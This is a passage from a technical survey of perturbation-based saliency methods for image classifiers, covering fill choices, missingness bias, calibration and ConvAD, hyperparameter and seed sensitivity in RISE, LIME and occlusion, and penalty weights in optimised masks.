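Schlegel and Hänsch also ran a deletion test, which needed its own fill. They could not use noise because the network labelled noisy regions as water regardless of what they had contained. Instead, they replaced water with the average background value and background with the average water value, and tracked the overlap between predicted and true water on a scale from 0 to 1. In Cluster V, with class-mean maps, which rank water first, the overlap fell to about 0.3 after the first 10% of deletions. With channel-minimum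 maps, it stayed close to 0.8 for much longer.

One flood-detection study concludes that maps ranking water above background agree better with the network's logic. However, the test is biased towards that conclusion because it replaces water with background, and a good flood detector should then stop reporting water there. The test also covered only 44 images, fewer than nine per cluster on average.

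Larger patches got larger scores and often mixed water with land, while superpixels followed the outlines of rivers more closely.

### Missingness bias

The dark patches in the flood images affected the prediction by resembling water. Jain and colleagues found that black patches can have a similar effect on ordinary photographs, and called this distortion missingness bias. Depending on which parts of a flatworm photograph they blacked out, ResNet-50 labelled it a cliff dwelling, a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword puzzle, which scattered black squares resemble.

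One study measured the bias caused by filling in removed regions, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. It removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels and compared ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, ViT-S. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a user can delete the tokens of unwanted patches instead of filling them in. The remaining tokens keep their positions.

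With half the patches blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated on a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S still spread its predictions almost evenly over the 1,000 classes when half its tokens were removed. ResNet-50 also changed its label quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, although this should have had little effect. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, its new labels were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. When ViT-S changed its label, the new one was usually related to the original.

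The results were similar for four other convolutional networks and for fills of average colour, random colour and random pixels. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias without removing it.

The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method. In an additional test, Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S too. ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens improved it further. So part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself.

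One experiment ran LIME with eight fill colours and measured how much the top-ranked patches agreed for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would, so a user who picks red instead of black may get an almost unrelated map of the same prediction. ViT-S dropped the tokens of removed patches, which requires no fill colour, so its explanations agreed perfectly. This agreement doesn't show that the maps are correct.

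In another test, they removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how many predictions stayed the same. For ResNet-50, it made little difference whether the ranking came from LIME on the same network, came from LIME on a different network or was random. For ViT-S, removing the patches ranked highest by its own LIME explanations clearly changed the most predictions. Blacking out any patches damaged ResNet-50's predictions so much that the test could not separate a good ranking from a bad one, so the result does not prove that its LIME maps were random.

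### Responses to inputs outside the training data

A common explanation for these failures is that masked images are out-of-distribution inputs, so nobody can tell whether the missing region or the unfamiliar image caused the drop. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this argument too weak in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For a given trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

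Their own objection is that if the fill never appeared in training, the data did not teach the model how to respond to it. The response then depends heavily on the model's design, its training settings and its random initial weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

Hase and colleagues give the example of a text classifier that rates the sentiment of single words. To explain a rating, a user replaces the word with a special mask token and subtracts the model's output for that token from the original rating. That output is arbitrary because the model never saw the mask token in training. Two copies of the model trained from different random seeds might both rate "excellent" at 0.9, but one might rate the mask token at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. The word would then get a score of 0.4 in the first copy and 0.1 in the second, even though both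 learned the same thing about it.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, meaning they convey different information from what people expect. The same applies to a grey square if the training photographs contained none. Networks often generalise sensibly to new inputs, so their response to a fill is not always arbitrary. But a score still needs checking against other fills, and ideally against the same architecture trained from another seed.

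### Sampling likely content

One remedy is to insert contents that could plausibly have been there. Zintgraf and colleagues did this with a method called prediction difference analysis, which extends a technique that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008. In the usual settings it works as follows:

1. Take a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a patch of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Draw ten replacements for the inner patch from a normal distribution over patches, given the pixels in the surrounding border.
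3. Run the network on each altered image and average the class probability.
4. Subtract log₂ of the new odds from log₂ of the original odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p).
5. Repeat this at every position, and give each pixel the average score of all the patches that covered it.

A positive score means the region is evidence for the class, and a negative score means evidence against it. In the train example, removing the train would give a score of 3.17 under the marginal method and 0.98 under the conditional one.

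Zintgraf and colleagues also tested a marginal version, which fills the removed region with patches from the same place in other images. On pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, the conditional version concentrated its scores more closely on the object. The marginal version gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. They consider this a flaw because they want a pixel to score highly only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours.

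A network can depend heavily on pixels that are easy to predict. A uniform red area may be decisive for "fire engine" even though any part of it can be predicted from the rest. Conditional sampling gives such an area a low score because it replaces any removed part with more red. Scores that lie closer to the object do not show that the network uses those pixels more, even though they look better.

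The method is also slow. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 46,225 positions for the inner patch, so drawing ten samples at each position requires about 460,000 runs of the network. Zintgraf and colleagues report 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG. Even then, the samples depend only on a narrow border around the patch, so they are guesses about local texture rather than whole objects.

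### Generated infill

A generative model can fill larger gaps convincingly. Chang and colleagues used one in FIDO (Fill-In Drop-Out), and Agarwal and Nguyen also proposed removing features with generative models. As Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) describe it in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, FIDO gives each pixel a probability of removal. It draws a random mask from these probabilities, fills the gaps with the generator, and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats these steps, adjusting the probabilities each time to solve either the deletion game or the preservation game. The final probabilities form the attribution map.

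Filling a removed region with realistic content makes the classifier less likely to react to a grey square instead of the missing object. According to Popescu and colleagues, it can also hide regions that matter, because a generator uses the surroundings to fill the gap with something strongly correlated with the original. If a train is removed but the rails remain, the generator will usually add another train, so the classifier's response hardly changes and the train seems unimportant. This problem gets worse as the generator gets better at predicting the missing content.

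Popescu and colleagues tried to avoid this with knockoffs, artificial values that follow the same statistical patterns as the originals but correlate with them as little as possible. They tested knockoffs only on handwritten digits, where the replacements tended to look like a typical example of a digit or like a shape complementary to the original. Replacing part of a 3 with part of an 8 can usefully show what separates the two digits, but it is not the same as removing the part.

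The fills were judged by whether random replacement made the image less similar to the original while the probability of the original class stayed high. This criterion is a problem when the replaced pixels contained the evidence for the class, because removing them should then lower the probability.

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) object more generally in *Activation-Deactivation* that using a generator to explain a classifier adds a second black box. When an attribution map looks odd, the user cannot easily tell whether the classifier depends on an unexpected region or the generator filled that region with something odd. The generator also has its own training data and errors.

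### Training with missing regions

Another remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of each text to every training batch, with the same label as the original. The copy kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words or word fragments. This made the models much more robust to masked inputs but lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of each image's patches blacked out at random. The model's predictions became more stable under masking, and its LIME maps now did better than random ones in the removal test. Retraining ViT-S with dropped tokens changed little, which suggests that it already handled missing patches well.

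Retraining is a poor fit for anyone who needs to explain a network already in use, because the explanations describe the retrained model, which may rely on different evidence. In the train example, the retraining data include photographs in which the mask hides the train but the label is still "train", so the network can learn that rails predict trains. A later map that gives the rails a high score would be accurate for the retrained network but wrong for the original.

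The objection no longer applies if developers train the network this way from the start and deploy that same network. This seems the simplest solution for a new model if the loss of accuracy is acceptable. It does not help someone who receives a finished model and cannot change it.

### Correcting the output

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) warn that a model can behave differently on perturbed inputs than it does in use. In their example, a vision transformer correctly classifies a brain scan as showing a tumour. When they mask irrelevant areas with black, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Their method leaves the network unchanged and corrects only its outputs.

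They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. If q(c) is the share of masked inputs that get label c and p(c) is the share of clean inputs that do, then

bias = Σ q(c) · log( q(c) / p(c) )

with the sum running over all classes. If half of the clean scans get the label "healthy" and masking raises this to 90%, the bias is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

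MCal replaces the vector z of raw class scores with Wz + b. It fits the matrix W and vector b so that the corrected output on a masked input agrees with the network's prediction on the clean input. It fits a separate correction for each fraction of masked features because the size of the bias varies with that fraction. The fitting problem is convex, so a standard optimizer can find the best correction of this form.

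Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal reduced the bias without reducing accuracy on clean inputs, and it often matched or beat retraining. This is good evidence that a simple correction can remove much of the overall skew towards certain classes.

Low bias is weaker evidence that the maps are right, because the measure uses only the total for each class. If half of the scans show a tumour and masking swaps every predicted label, the totals stay the same and the bias is zero. The correction is also fitted to reproduce the original prediction, regardless of what the mask covers. When the mask hides the tumour itself, the target is still "tumour", which can make a real loss of evidence look smaller.

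Sridhar and colleagues also report that LIME and SHAP (an attribution method based on Shapley values) gave better explanations on brain scans after the correction. They judged this by how much of the model's confidence remained when only the top-ranked features were visible. But the correction fits the model to preserve its predictions on masked inputs, so this score could improve even if the ranking did not. A fairer test would compare the improvement with that for a random ranking.

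MCal needs the raw class scores, which some commercial services do not provide. It can also overfit when there are many classes. With two classes, W and b contain six numbers, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes they contain about a million.

### Switching off part of the network

Chanchal and colleagues tried to give convolutional networks something like the token dropping of vision transformers. Their framework, Activation-Deactivation, removes a region by suppressing the internal values that depend on it. The version for convolutional networks, ConvAD, carries the mask along with the image. After each convolution, it calculates what fraction of the inputs to each internal value was visible. If that fraction is at or below a threshold τ, ConvAD sets the value to zero before it can influence the next stage. The modified network needs no retraining and gives the same outputs as the original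 when nothing is masked.

Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2, with 150 images from each of three datasets. For each image they searched for a minimal sufficient region, once with ConvAD and once with each of several fills. They then pasted each region onto 100 plain backgrounds of different colours and counted how often the label stayed the same. ConvAD's regions did best in most cases, and they report an average advantage of 30 to 40%. No single fill was consistently second best across networks and datasets.

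The label was much harder to preserve on backgrounds from real photographs of other classes. When the search required the region to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, ConvAD's label stayed the same on only about 20% of these backgrounds. A photograph of a different object gives the network more reason to prefer another class than a plain background does. Sufficiency therefore still depends on the background, even when the method uses no fill.

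ConvAD also found different regions from those found with the usual fills. The regions from the usual fills overlapped one another by 0.56 to 0.78 (0 means no overlap and 1 means identical regions), but they overlapped ConvAD's regions by at most 0.47. In a picture of a platypus, only ConvAD's region contained any of the animal. People would expect the region to include the animal, but the other regions also produced the label "platypus", each with its own fill, so they cannot be dismissed as errors.

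Chanchal and colleagues acknowledge that the removal is incomplete. A filter at the edge of the mask covers both visible and hidden pixels, and the network cannot separate their effects afterwards. Their tests used τ = 0, which keeps a value if any of its inputs was visible. Scattered masks leak more information from hidden pixels because they have more edges. The method also needs access to the network's internals and so far works only for convolutional networks.

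ConvAD also calls for caution because it moves the fill from the image to the inside of the network. The next layer still receives a zero where the suppressed value was, and that zero is not necessarily neutral. Missing values can cause problems even for models that accept them directly. Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost, a decision-tree method with built-in support for missing values, showed more bias on two medical datasets when it used that support than when they filled the gaps with average values.

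## Patch size, superpixels and random seeds

The fill is only one of the settings a user has to choose. Occlusion also needs a patch size and a step, LIME needs a number of superpixels and a number of samples, and RISE needs a grid, a probability of keeping each cell and a number of masks. Methods that draw masks at random also need a seed, a number that determines which masks they draw. Researchers call these settings hyperparameters. Two people can explain the same prediction with the same method and get different maps because their settings differ, and whether that is a fault depends on the setting.

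### Three reasons why a map changes

Sampling noise is the difference between the map a method produces from a limited number of random masks and the map it would produce from an unlimited number. If two runs of RISE differ only in their seeds, any difference between their maps is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of masks grows.

Scale is the size of the parts that the method removes together. Covering a 5 by 5 pixel square tests the network differently from covering a 53 by 53 pixel square, and the results can differ even when the method has no randomness.

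A setting is an arbitrary choice if it affects the map even with unlimited samples, but the user's question gives no reason to prefer one value over another. Examples are using a patch of 52 or 53 pixels, or running a mask search for 300 or 310 steps. The fill is often an arbitrary choice too, and the flood maps changed sign when it changed.

Sensitivity to scale is not a defect if whoever publishes the map states the scale. Sampling noise is an error in a single run, and more computation reduces it. Sensitivity to an arbitrary choice is a defect of the method itself, because two careful people asking the same question get different answers and neither can show that the other is wrong.

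A random seed can cause either sampling noise or an arbitrary difference between explanations. In LIME, the seed determines which masks are sampled, so its effect shrinks as more samples are drawn. In meaningful perturbations, the seed can determine the mask from which the search starts. Two searches that settle on different regions may still disagree after running longer, and both regions may be correct. If the classifier needs both the bird's head and its wing, deleting either one works equally well in the deletion game, and the seed may determine which one the search returns.

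### How RISE's error falls with the number of masks

RISE's score for a pixel λ is an average of N independent terms of the form f(x ⊙ M) · M(λ) / p, where p is the probability that a mask keeps the pixel. If mask values are 0 or 1, the variance of one term is

Var = S² · (1 − p) / p + v / p

where S is the exact score and v is the variance of the response over the masks that keep the pixel. (The mean of the squared term is (S² + v) / p, and subtracting S² gives the formula.) The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the exact score, is √(Var / N). Halving it therefore takes four times as many masks.

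The first part of the variance would remain even if the response never changed. It arises because some pixels are kept by more masks than others by chance, while Petsiuk and colleagues divide by the expected number, N · p. Dividing by the actual number of masks that kept the pixel removes almost all of this part and needs no extra runs. The table assumes p = 0.5, an exact score of 0.5 and a response with a standard deviation of 0.3.

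| Masks | Standard error, dividing by N · p | Standard error, dividing by the actual count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| 4,000 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 32,768 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

RISE's soft masks change these values somewhat, but the error still falls with the square root of N.

Even an error of 0.007 can be conspicuous in a heatmap, because software usually stretches the colours from the lowest score to the highest. If all the exact scores lie within 0.02 of each other, that error is about a third of the colour range. Scores easily end up close together when a picture contains the same evidence several times. Suppose a picture shows five fish, and the response is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, each fish scores 1 and an empty region scores 0.97, because a random mask nearly always leaves some fish in view. With 8,000 masks, this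 gap of 0.03 is only twice its standard error, but lowering p to 0.1 widens it to 0.59, which is 15 times its standard error.

Something similar may explain a result that Brunke, Agrawal and George report in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021). They ran RISE three times on a goldfish photograph with ResNet-50, using 32,768 masks each time, four times the usual number. The three maps still disagreed at p = 0.5 but agreed at p = 0.1, though only once the number of masks was close to the full 32,768. However, lowering p also changes what RISE measures, to how much a region matters when nearly everything else is hidden.

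Brunke and colleagues also report that only 389 of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs gave consistent maps at the standard settings, even with 32,768 masks. They counted maps as consistent if the distance between runs stayed below a threshold, which they set at the peak of the histogram of those same distances. They checked by eye that this gave sensible results, but a cut-off at the most common distance will class many images as inconsistent however accurate the method is. The goldfish maps are therefore better evidence that the usual 8,000 masks can be too few.

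The number of masks needed also depends on the grid. *SWAG*, a paper on explaining convolutional networks with superpixels, points out that LIME and RISE need more runs when they divide the image into more parts. If the response is a sum of separate contributions, halving the side of each cell splits a region's effect among four cells. Each cell has a quarter of the effect but about as much noise as before, so keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes about 16 times as many masks.

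However, a coarser grid does not reliably make the maps more consistent. When Brunke and colleagues increased the grid from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, the distance between runs rose for a photograph of Yorkshire terriers and fell for one of pugs. The finer grid separated the individual dogs more clearly in both photographs. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* likewise found that small occlusions tend to give more precise maps when a picture contains several objects of the same class.

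### How much to remove at once

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered parts of one photograph with grey patches of several sizes. The resulting attribution maps focused on the main subject only when the patches were large.

If the network's response were a sum of separate contributions from each pixel, the drop from hiding a patch would be the sum of the drops from hiding each of its pixels. A larger patch would then only blur the single-pixel map. Any other difference between maps made with different patch sizes shows that the effect of hiding one pixel depends on which others are hidden.

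Ancona and colleagues express this with a property they call Sensitivity-n. A map A has it if, for every set S of n features,

Σ A(i) = f(x) − f(x without S)

where the sum runs over the features in S. Removing one feature at a time satisfies it for n = 1 by construction. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from the fill to the image, satisfies it when n is the total number of features. Ancona and colleagues prove that neither method, nor the three other gradient-based methods they studied, satisfies it for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

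In the bird photograph, for example, if either the head or the wing is enough for the full response, hiding one of them doesn't change the response, but hiding both lowers it by 0.8. The scores for head and wing would each have to be 0 to match hiding one part (n = 1), and add up to 0.8 to match hiding both (n = 2). No map can meet both conditions, so any map of this network has to favour some scale over others.

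To measure how well real attribution maps fit different values of n, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of n features for each input and correlated the sum of the scores in each set with the actual drop in the response. For one-at-a-time occlusion, the correlation fell as n grew in every experiment. On one handwritten zero, removing the pixels ranked highest by occlusion had more effect at first than removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients, but the order reversed after about 20 pixels. Because the random sets consisted of scattered pixels, these results show the effect of the number of pixels removed but provide little evidence about the best shape or size for a patch.

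Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested the effect of patch size on two images of a tennis ball on a black background, each 224 by 224 pixels. The ball was 19 pixels wide in one image and 84 in the other, and they ran occlusion on both with patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide. The three smallest patches gave blank maps for the large ball. For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball.

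Both results follow from the sizes of the patch and the ball. A patch 29 pixels wide hides at most 15% of the large ball, leaving enough visible for the network to recognise. A patch 53 pixels wide overlaps the small ball whenever the patch's centre is within a square of 71 by 71 pixels, and covers the ball completely whenever its centre is within a square of 35 by 35. Occlusion records the drop in response at the patch's centre, so even if only complete coverage lowers the response, the highlighted square is almost twice as wide as the ball.

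Both maps accurately record what the patches did. A blank map means that no patch of that size changes the prediction, but a reader may conclude that the network ignored the ball. The enlarged square shows where a patch has an effect, but a reader may mistake it for the outline of the evidence. Matching the patch to the size of the object would help, but a user with an unfamiliar photograph does not know in advance how large the evidence is. In a photograph of a white fence, even the 53-pixel patch left the map almost empty.

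### Seven methods on 1,735 photographs

The tennis balls were a side test in a much larger study. Bansal and colleagues examined seven attribution methods: four based on gradients, plus occlusion, LIME and meaningful perturbations. They changed one hyperparameter at a time and compared each new map with a reference map of the same image.

The four classifiers were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and robust versions of the same networks. The robust versions had been through adversarial training, which shows a network images with small changes designed to cause mistakes, so that it learns to ignore such changes. They were less accurate on ImageNet, at 51% instead of 69% for GoogLeNet and 56% instead of 76% for ResNet-50. The test images were a random sample of 1,735 validation photographs that all four networks classified correctly, so difficult photographs are probably under-represented.

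Bansal and colleagues compared maps by the rank order of the pixels, the direction of edges, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. Since two different maps could be equally good, they also tracked accuracy with the deletion score, the insertion score (starting from an all-zero image instead of a blurred one), and the localisation error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object.

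The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50, along with the similarity for its robust version. The number after ± is the standard deviation across settings for each image, averaged over all images.

| Setting varied | SSIM | SSIM, robust version | Localisation error | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, random seed | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Meaningful perturbations, random seed | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.27 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
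| Occlusion, patches of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Occlusion, patches of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.48 ± 0.15 |

In a typical image, changing the random seed moved LIME's localisation error by about half its average value, although the seed has nothing to do with the photograph or the network. The edges in LIME's maps stayed similar from run to run, probably because every run used the same superpixels and only their scores changed. Going from 500 to 1,000 samples also changed the maps, so 500 samples were too few to produce stable maps.

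The one-pixel changes in patch size hardly altered the maps, but they had a surprisingly large effect on localisation. Bansal and colleagues describe the spread as about 10% of the mean, but their tabulated values give 26% for GoogLeNet, 25% for ResNet-50, and 12% and 18% for the robust versions. They probably meant 10 percentage points, since the standard deviations for the two ordinary networks are 0.09 and 0.12. Localisation usually uses a cut-off to turn the map into a region, so a slight change in the map's scores may add or remove a large area. If so, part of the instability comes from the localisation test rather than from occlusion.

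The effect of an arbitrary choice is clearest in the meaningful perturbations method, where the user must decide how many steps to run the search for a mask. The standard is 300, and Bansal and colleagues also tried 10, 150 and 450. On a photograph of a studio couch, the mask for an ordinary ResNet-50 looked stable at step 209, noisy at 289 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. The search for the robust network settled within about 10 steps. A user comparing the two networks could therefore reach different conclusions depending on when the search stopped.

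Increasing the blur radius from 5 to 30 made the maps for ordinary ResNet-50 more scattered but those for the robust version smoother and more concentrated, so a radius that works well for one network may not suit another. Fong and Vedaldi originally avoided a random start by beginning with a circular mask that removes 99% of the response. Bansal and colleagues object that this biases the search towards photographs with an object in the middle, which are common in ImageNet.

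Robust networks generally had more stable maps. Across the settings in the main comparison, their accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less than those of ordinary networks. However, robust ResNet-50 did worse on SSIM under large changes in the occlusion patch, and the advantage was inconsistent for LIME. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network resistant to small changes in many pixels but not to the loss of whole patches or superpixels.

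### Why averages over a dataset hide the problem

Papers usually report a method's mean score over thousands of images. Suppose a patch one pixel larger raises the score by 0.1 on half of the images and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half. The mean stays the same, although every map's score has changed. Someone interpreting a single medical scan would still be affected by the change.

The same effect makes the most striking numbers in the study harder to interpret. To find which hyperparameters matter most, Bansal and colleagues calculated the mean insertion score over all images for each setting and measured how much these means varied. In LIME, changing the number of superpixels caused 130.5 times as much variation as changing the seed. In meaningful perturbations, the number of steps caused 74 times as much variation as the seed, and the blur radius 16.6 times as much.

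These ratios understate how much the seed matters for a single image. A new seed improves the results for some images and worsens them for others at random, so its effects mostly cancel in the mean. If the effects are independent across images, averaging over 1,735 images divides their spread by about 42, the square root of 1,735. For LIME on ResNet-50, the typical spread of 0.04 in one image falls to about 0.001 in the mean. Changing the number of superpixels can shift the results for most images in the same direction, and averaging does not reduce a shared shift.

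Dividing the reported ratios by 42 gives a rough minimum for a single image: about 3 for the number of superpixels, 1.8 for the number of steps and 0.4 for the blur radius. The true ratios may be higher, because averaging also partly cancels the effects of these settings. But a ratio of 130 for the whole dataset is compatible with a ratio of 3 for one photograph, where the blur radius may matter less than the seed. The large ratios help someone tuning a method for a benchmark, but they don't mean that a user can ignore the seed.

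### Which part of the method matters most

Much research on perturbation methods concerns the formula that turns responses into scores. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2025) started from RISE and tried many combinations of its parts. They varied how they drew the masks, divided the image into segments, smoothed the masks and calculated the attributions, and whether they scored whole segments or individual pixels.

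The formula for calculating attributions had little effect on the quality of the maps. The segmentation method and the choice between scoring segments and scoring pixels had a significant effect, although researchers seldom study either. This agrees with the SAM result for LIME, in which the number of superpixels changed the average score far more than the seed did.

This finding is compatible with the earlier example of two dogs and a lawn, where occlusion, RISE and a linear fit gave different scores for the same classifier. Pihlgren and Främling judged quality with a proxy score, and the usual proxies, such as deletion and insertion, depend only on the order in which a map ranks the regions. RISE and the linear fit both rank the dogs above the lawn, so a deletion test cannot distinguish them even though their scores have different meanings. The formula may therefore matter little for finding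 the top regions but a great deal for interpreting the scores.

Someone who wants a better ranking should work on the segmentation before trying another formula. The choice of segmentation is still arbitrary, because two algorithms can each produce about 50 superpixels with different outlines, and we have no reason to prefer either for explaining the network's prediction.

### Possible remedies

The right way to reduce sampling noise is to draw more samples, and the user can check whether there are enough without extra runs. For RISE with 8,000 masks, the user can split the masks into ten batches of 800 and make a map from each. At every pixel, the standard deviation across the ten maps divided by √10 estimates the standard error of the full map. Differences smaller than about two standard errors should not influence the interpretation. However, extra samples only bring the map closer to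 the exact result for the chosen settings, so they cannot show whether 50 superpixels were a better choice than 150.

Averaging over several patch sizes reduces the risk that a poorly chosen size leaves the map blank, but the average is harder to interpret because it no longer gives the drop for any particular removal. Large patches also tend to cause larger drops and so dominate the average, and the user still has to choose which sizes to include. For most purposes, two or three separate maps, each labelled with its patch size, are more informative. If removing small patches has no effect but removing large ones does, the network can probably use nearby evidence when a small patch is missing, and an average would hide this.

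Averaging can also make different networks look more alike. Bansal and colleagues found this with SmoothGrad, a gradient method that averages maps over noisy copies of the image. As the number of copies increased, the maps for ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times more similar to the plain gradient maps for robust ResNet-50. The networks themselves had not changed, so the similarity added by smoothing is not evidence that they work the same way.

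The best available response to arbitrary choices is to compute maps under several reasonable settings and report how much they vary. If a region stays at the top across several seeds, segmentations and stopping points, the user knows that the conclusion does not depend on any one of them. It is also worth reporting when a region appears in only half of the maps. Ten settings take about ten times the computation of one, which is manageable for a single photograph.

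The spread across seeds identifies unreliable maps more easily than it confirms good ones. A narrow spread does not prove that a map is correct, since an edge detector that ignored the network would return the same map for every seed. A wide spread is not always a sign of error either, because two regions may both be valid answers and the method may return one at random.

Switching to a robust network would make some maps more stable, but the robust networks in this study were 18 or 19 percentage points less accurate than the standard ones. As with retraining on masked images, the maps would no longer describe the network that made the original prediction.

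The easiest remedy is to agree on fixed defaults, such as a standard patch size and seed. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) define reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same methods, data and code, and replicability as getting consistent results on the same question with new data or methods. Fixed defaults provide reproducibility but not replicability, because if everyone runs LIME with seed 0, they all get the same map with the same sampling error.

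Defaults are still useful because they stop researchers from trying settings until a map looks convincing, and they make explanations of different images easier to compare. But the default of 300 steps for meaningful perturbations was far more than the robust networks needed, while the masks for ordinary ResNet-50 were still changing at step 449. Anyone who used the default would have got the same couch map, with no sign that a few more steps could change it.

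## Optimised masks and their penalty weights

Occlusion, LIME and RISE use masks that don't depend on the network's response. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* uses the response to improve a single mask step by step, until it finds a small region whose removal makes the response drop sharply. The user controls the region's size with a penalty weight, which sets how much the response must drop to justify removing each extra unit of area.

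### Searching with gradients

Let f(m) be the response after the fill has replaced everything that mask m removes. The deletion game looks for the mask that minimises

f(m) + λ · Σ (1 − m(u))

where the sum adds up how much the mask removes at each position u. The preservation game minimises

λ · Σ m(u) − f(m)

The method minimises either objective by gradient descent. It computes how the objective would change if each mask value rose slightly, moves all the values a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. A single gradient can miss important regions when the response is saturated, but this search computes a new gradient for each partly hidden image.

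The starting mask matters for the same reason. If a bird's head and wing are each enough for the label, small changes to the photograph barely affect the network's response. A search that started from the complete photograph would be guided only by the area penalty, which favours removing nothing. Fong and Vedaldi start with most of the object blurred, so restoring either part raises the response.

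Their full objective for the deletion game has three terms:

λ₁ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · Σ |∇m(u)|^β + E[ f(m) ]

The middle term is a total-variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values after raising them to the power β. The last term is the average response over small random shifts of the image, known as jitter, so that a mask cannot depend on exact alignment with particular pixels. The published method has ten settings:

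| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate (size of each step) | 0.1 |
| Iterations | 300 |
| Area weight λ₁ | 0.0001 |
| Smoothness weight λ₂ | 0.01 |
| Exponent β | 3 |
| Mask resolution | 28 by 28, enlarged eightfold |
| Blur applied to the enlarged mask | 5 |
| Jitter | 4 (random shifts of 0 to 3 pixels) |
| Maximum blur applied to the image | 10 |
| Starting mask | Smallest central circle that suppresses the response by 99% |

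One iteration works as follows:

1. Enlarge the 784 mask values to 224 by 224 and blur the result.
2. Shift the image by a random amount.
3. Blur the image wherever the mask is low, and run the network.
4. Add the two penalties to the class probability.
5. Compute the gradient for all 784 values and update them.

The printed formula for the image blur mistakenly sets the blur width to 10 · m(u), which would blur the pixels the mask keeps. Fong and colleagues later used 1 − m(u), which fits the rest of the method.

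Fong and Vedaldi had noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more than their feet, and they also used the masks to test this on 3,558 photographs with marked eyes and feet. In all 76 animal classes, the masks removed more on average at the eyes than at the feet. Lower mask values mean more removal, and the value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. The starting mask may explain part of the difference, because the search starts from a circle in the middle of the photograph and feet are often near the edge.

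### Three quantities without a common unit

Fong and colleagues object to the objective itself, whatever the quality of the search. Their argument has three steps:

1. The response, the area and the smoothness are "not commensurate". The response is a probability or a class score, the area is an amount of image, and the smoothness is a sum of powers of differences.
2. A penalty weight is therefore an exchange rate between unlike quantities, and neither the network nor the photograph determines the right rate. The weight has no meaning of its own.
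3. Masks made with different weights are therefore hard to compare.

A penalty weight, such as the published area weight of 0.0001, means little unless we know which values the penalty adds up. If it adds up the 784 values of the small mask, the penalty for removing the whole image is 0.078. If it adds up the 50,176 pixels of the enlarged mask, the penalty is 5.02, more than any change in a probability could offset.

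To see what the weight does, suppose a preservation search can choose among equally smooth masks of five sizes. The table gives the best response at each size, followed by that response minus the weight times the mask's area as a fraction of the image.

| Area kept | Response | Weight 0.5 | Weight 3 | Weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
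| 15% | 0.82 | 0.745 | 0.37 | −0.38 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.70 |

For the same network and photograph, a weight of 0.5 selects the 20% mask, 3 selects the 10% mask and 8 selects the 5% mask. Any weight between 1 and 6 selects the 10% mask, so the result can look stable over a wide range of weights and then suddenly halve or double in area.

No penalty weight makes the 15% mask optimal, because it scores higher than the 10% mask only if the weight is below 0.4, and higher than the 20% mask only if the weight is above 1.6. On a graph of response against area, the straight line from the 10% mask to the 20% mask passes through 0.85 at 15%, and the actual response of 0.82 lies below it. Maximising a weighted sum of response and area never produces a mask that lies below such a line. A user who wants the smallest region with a response of at least 0.81 therefore needs the 15% mask but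 cannot find it by tuning the weight.

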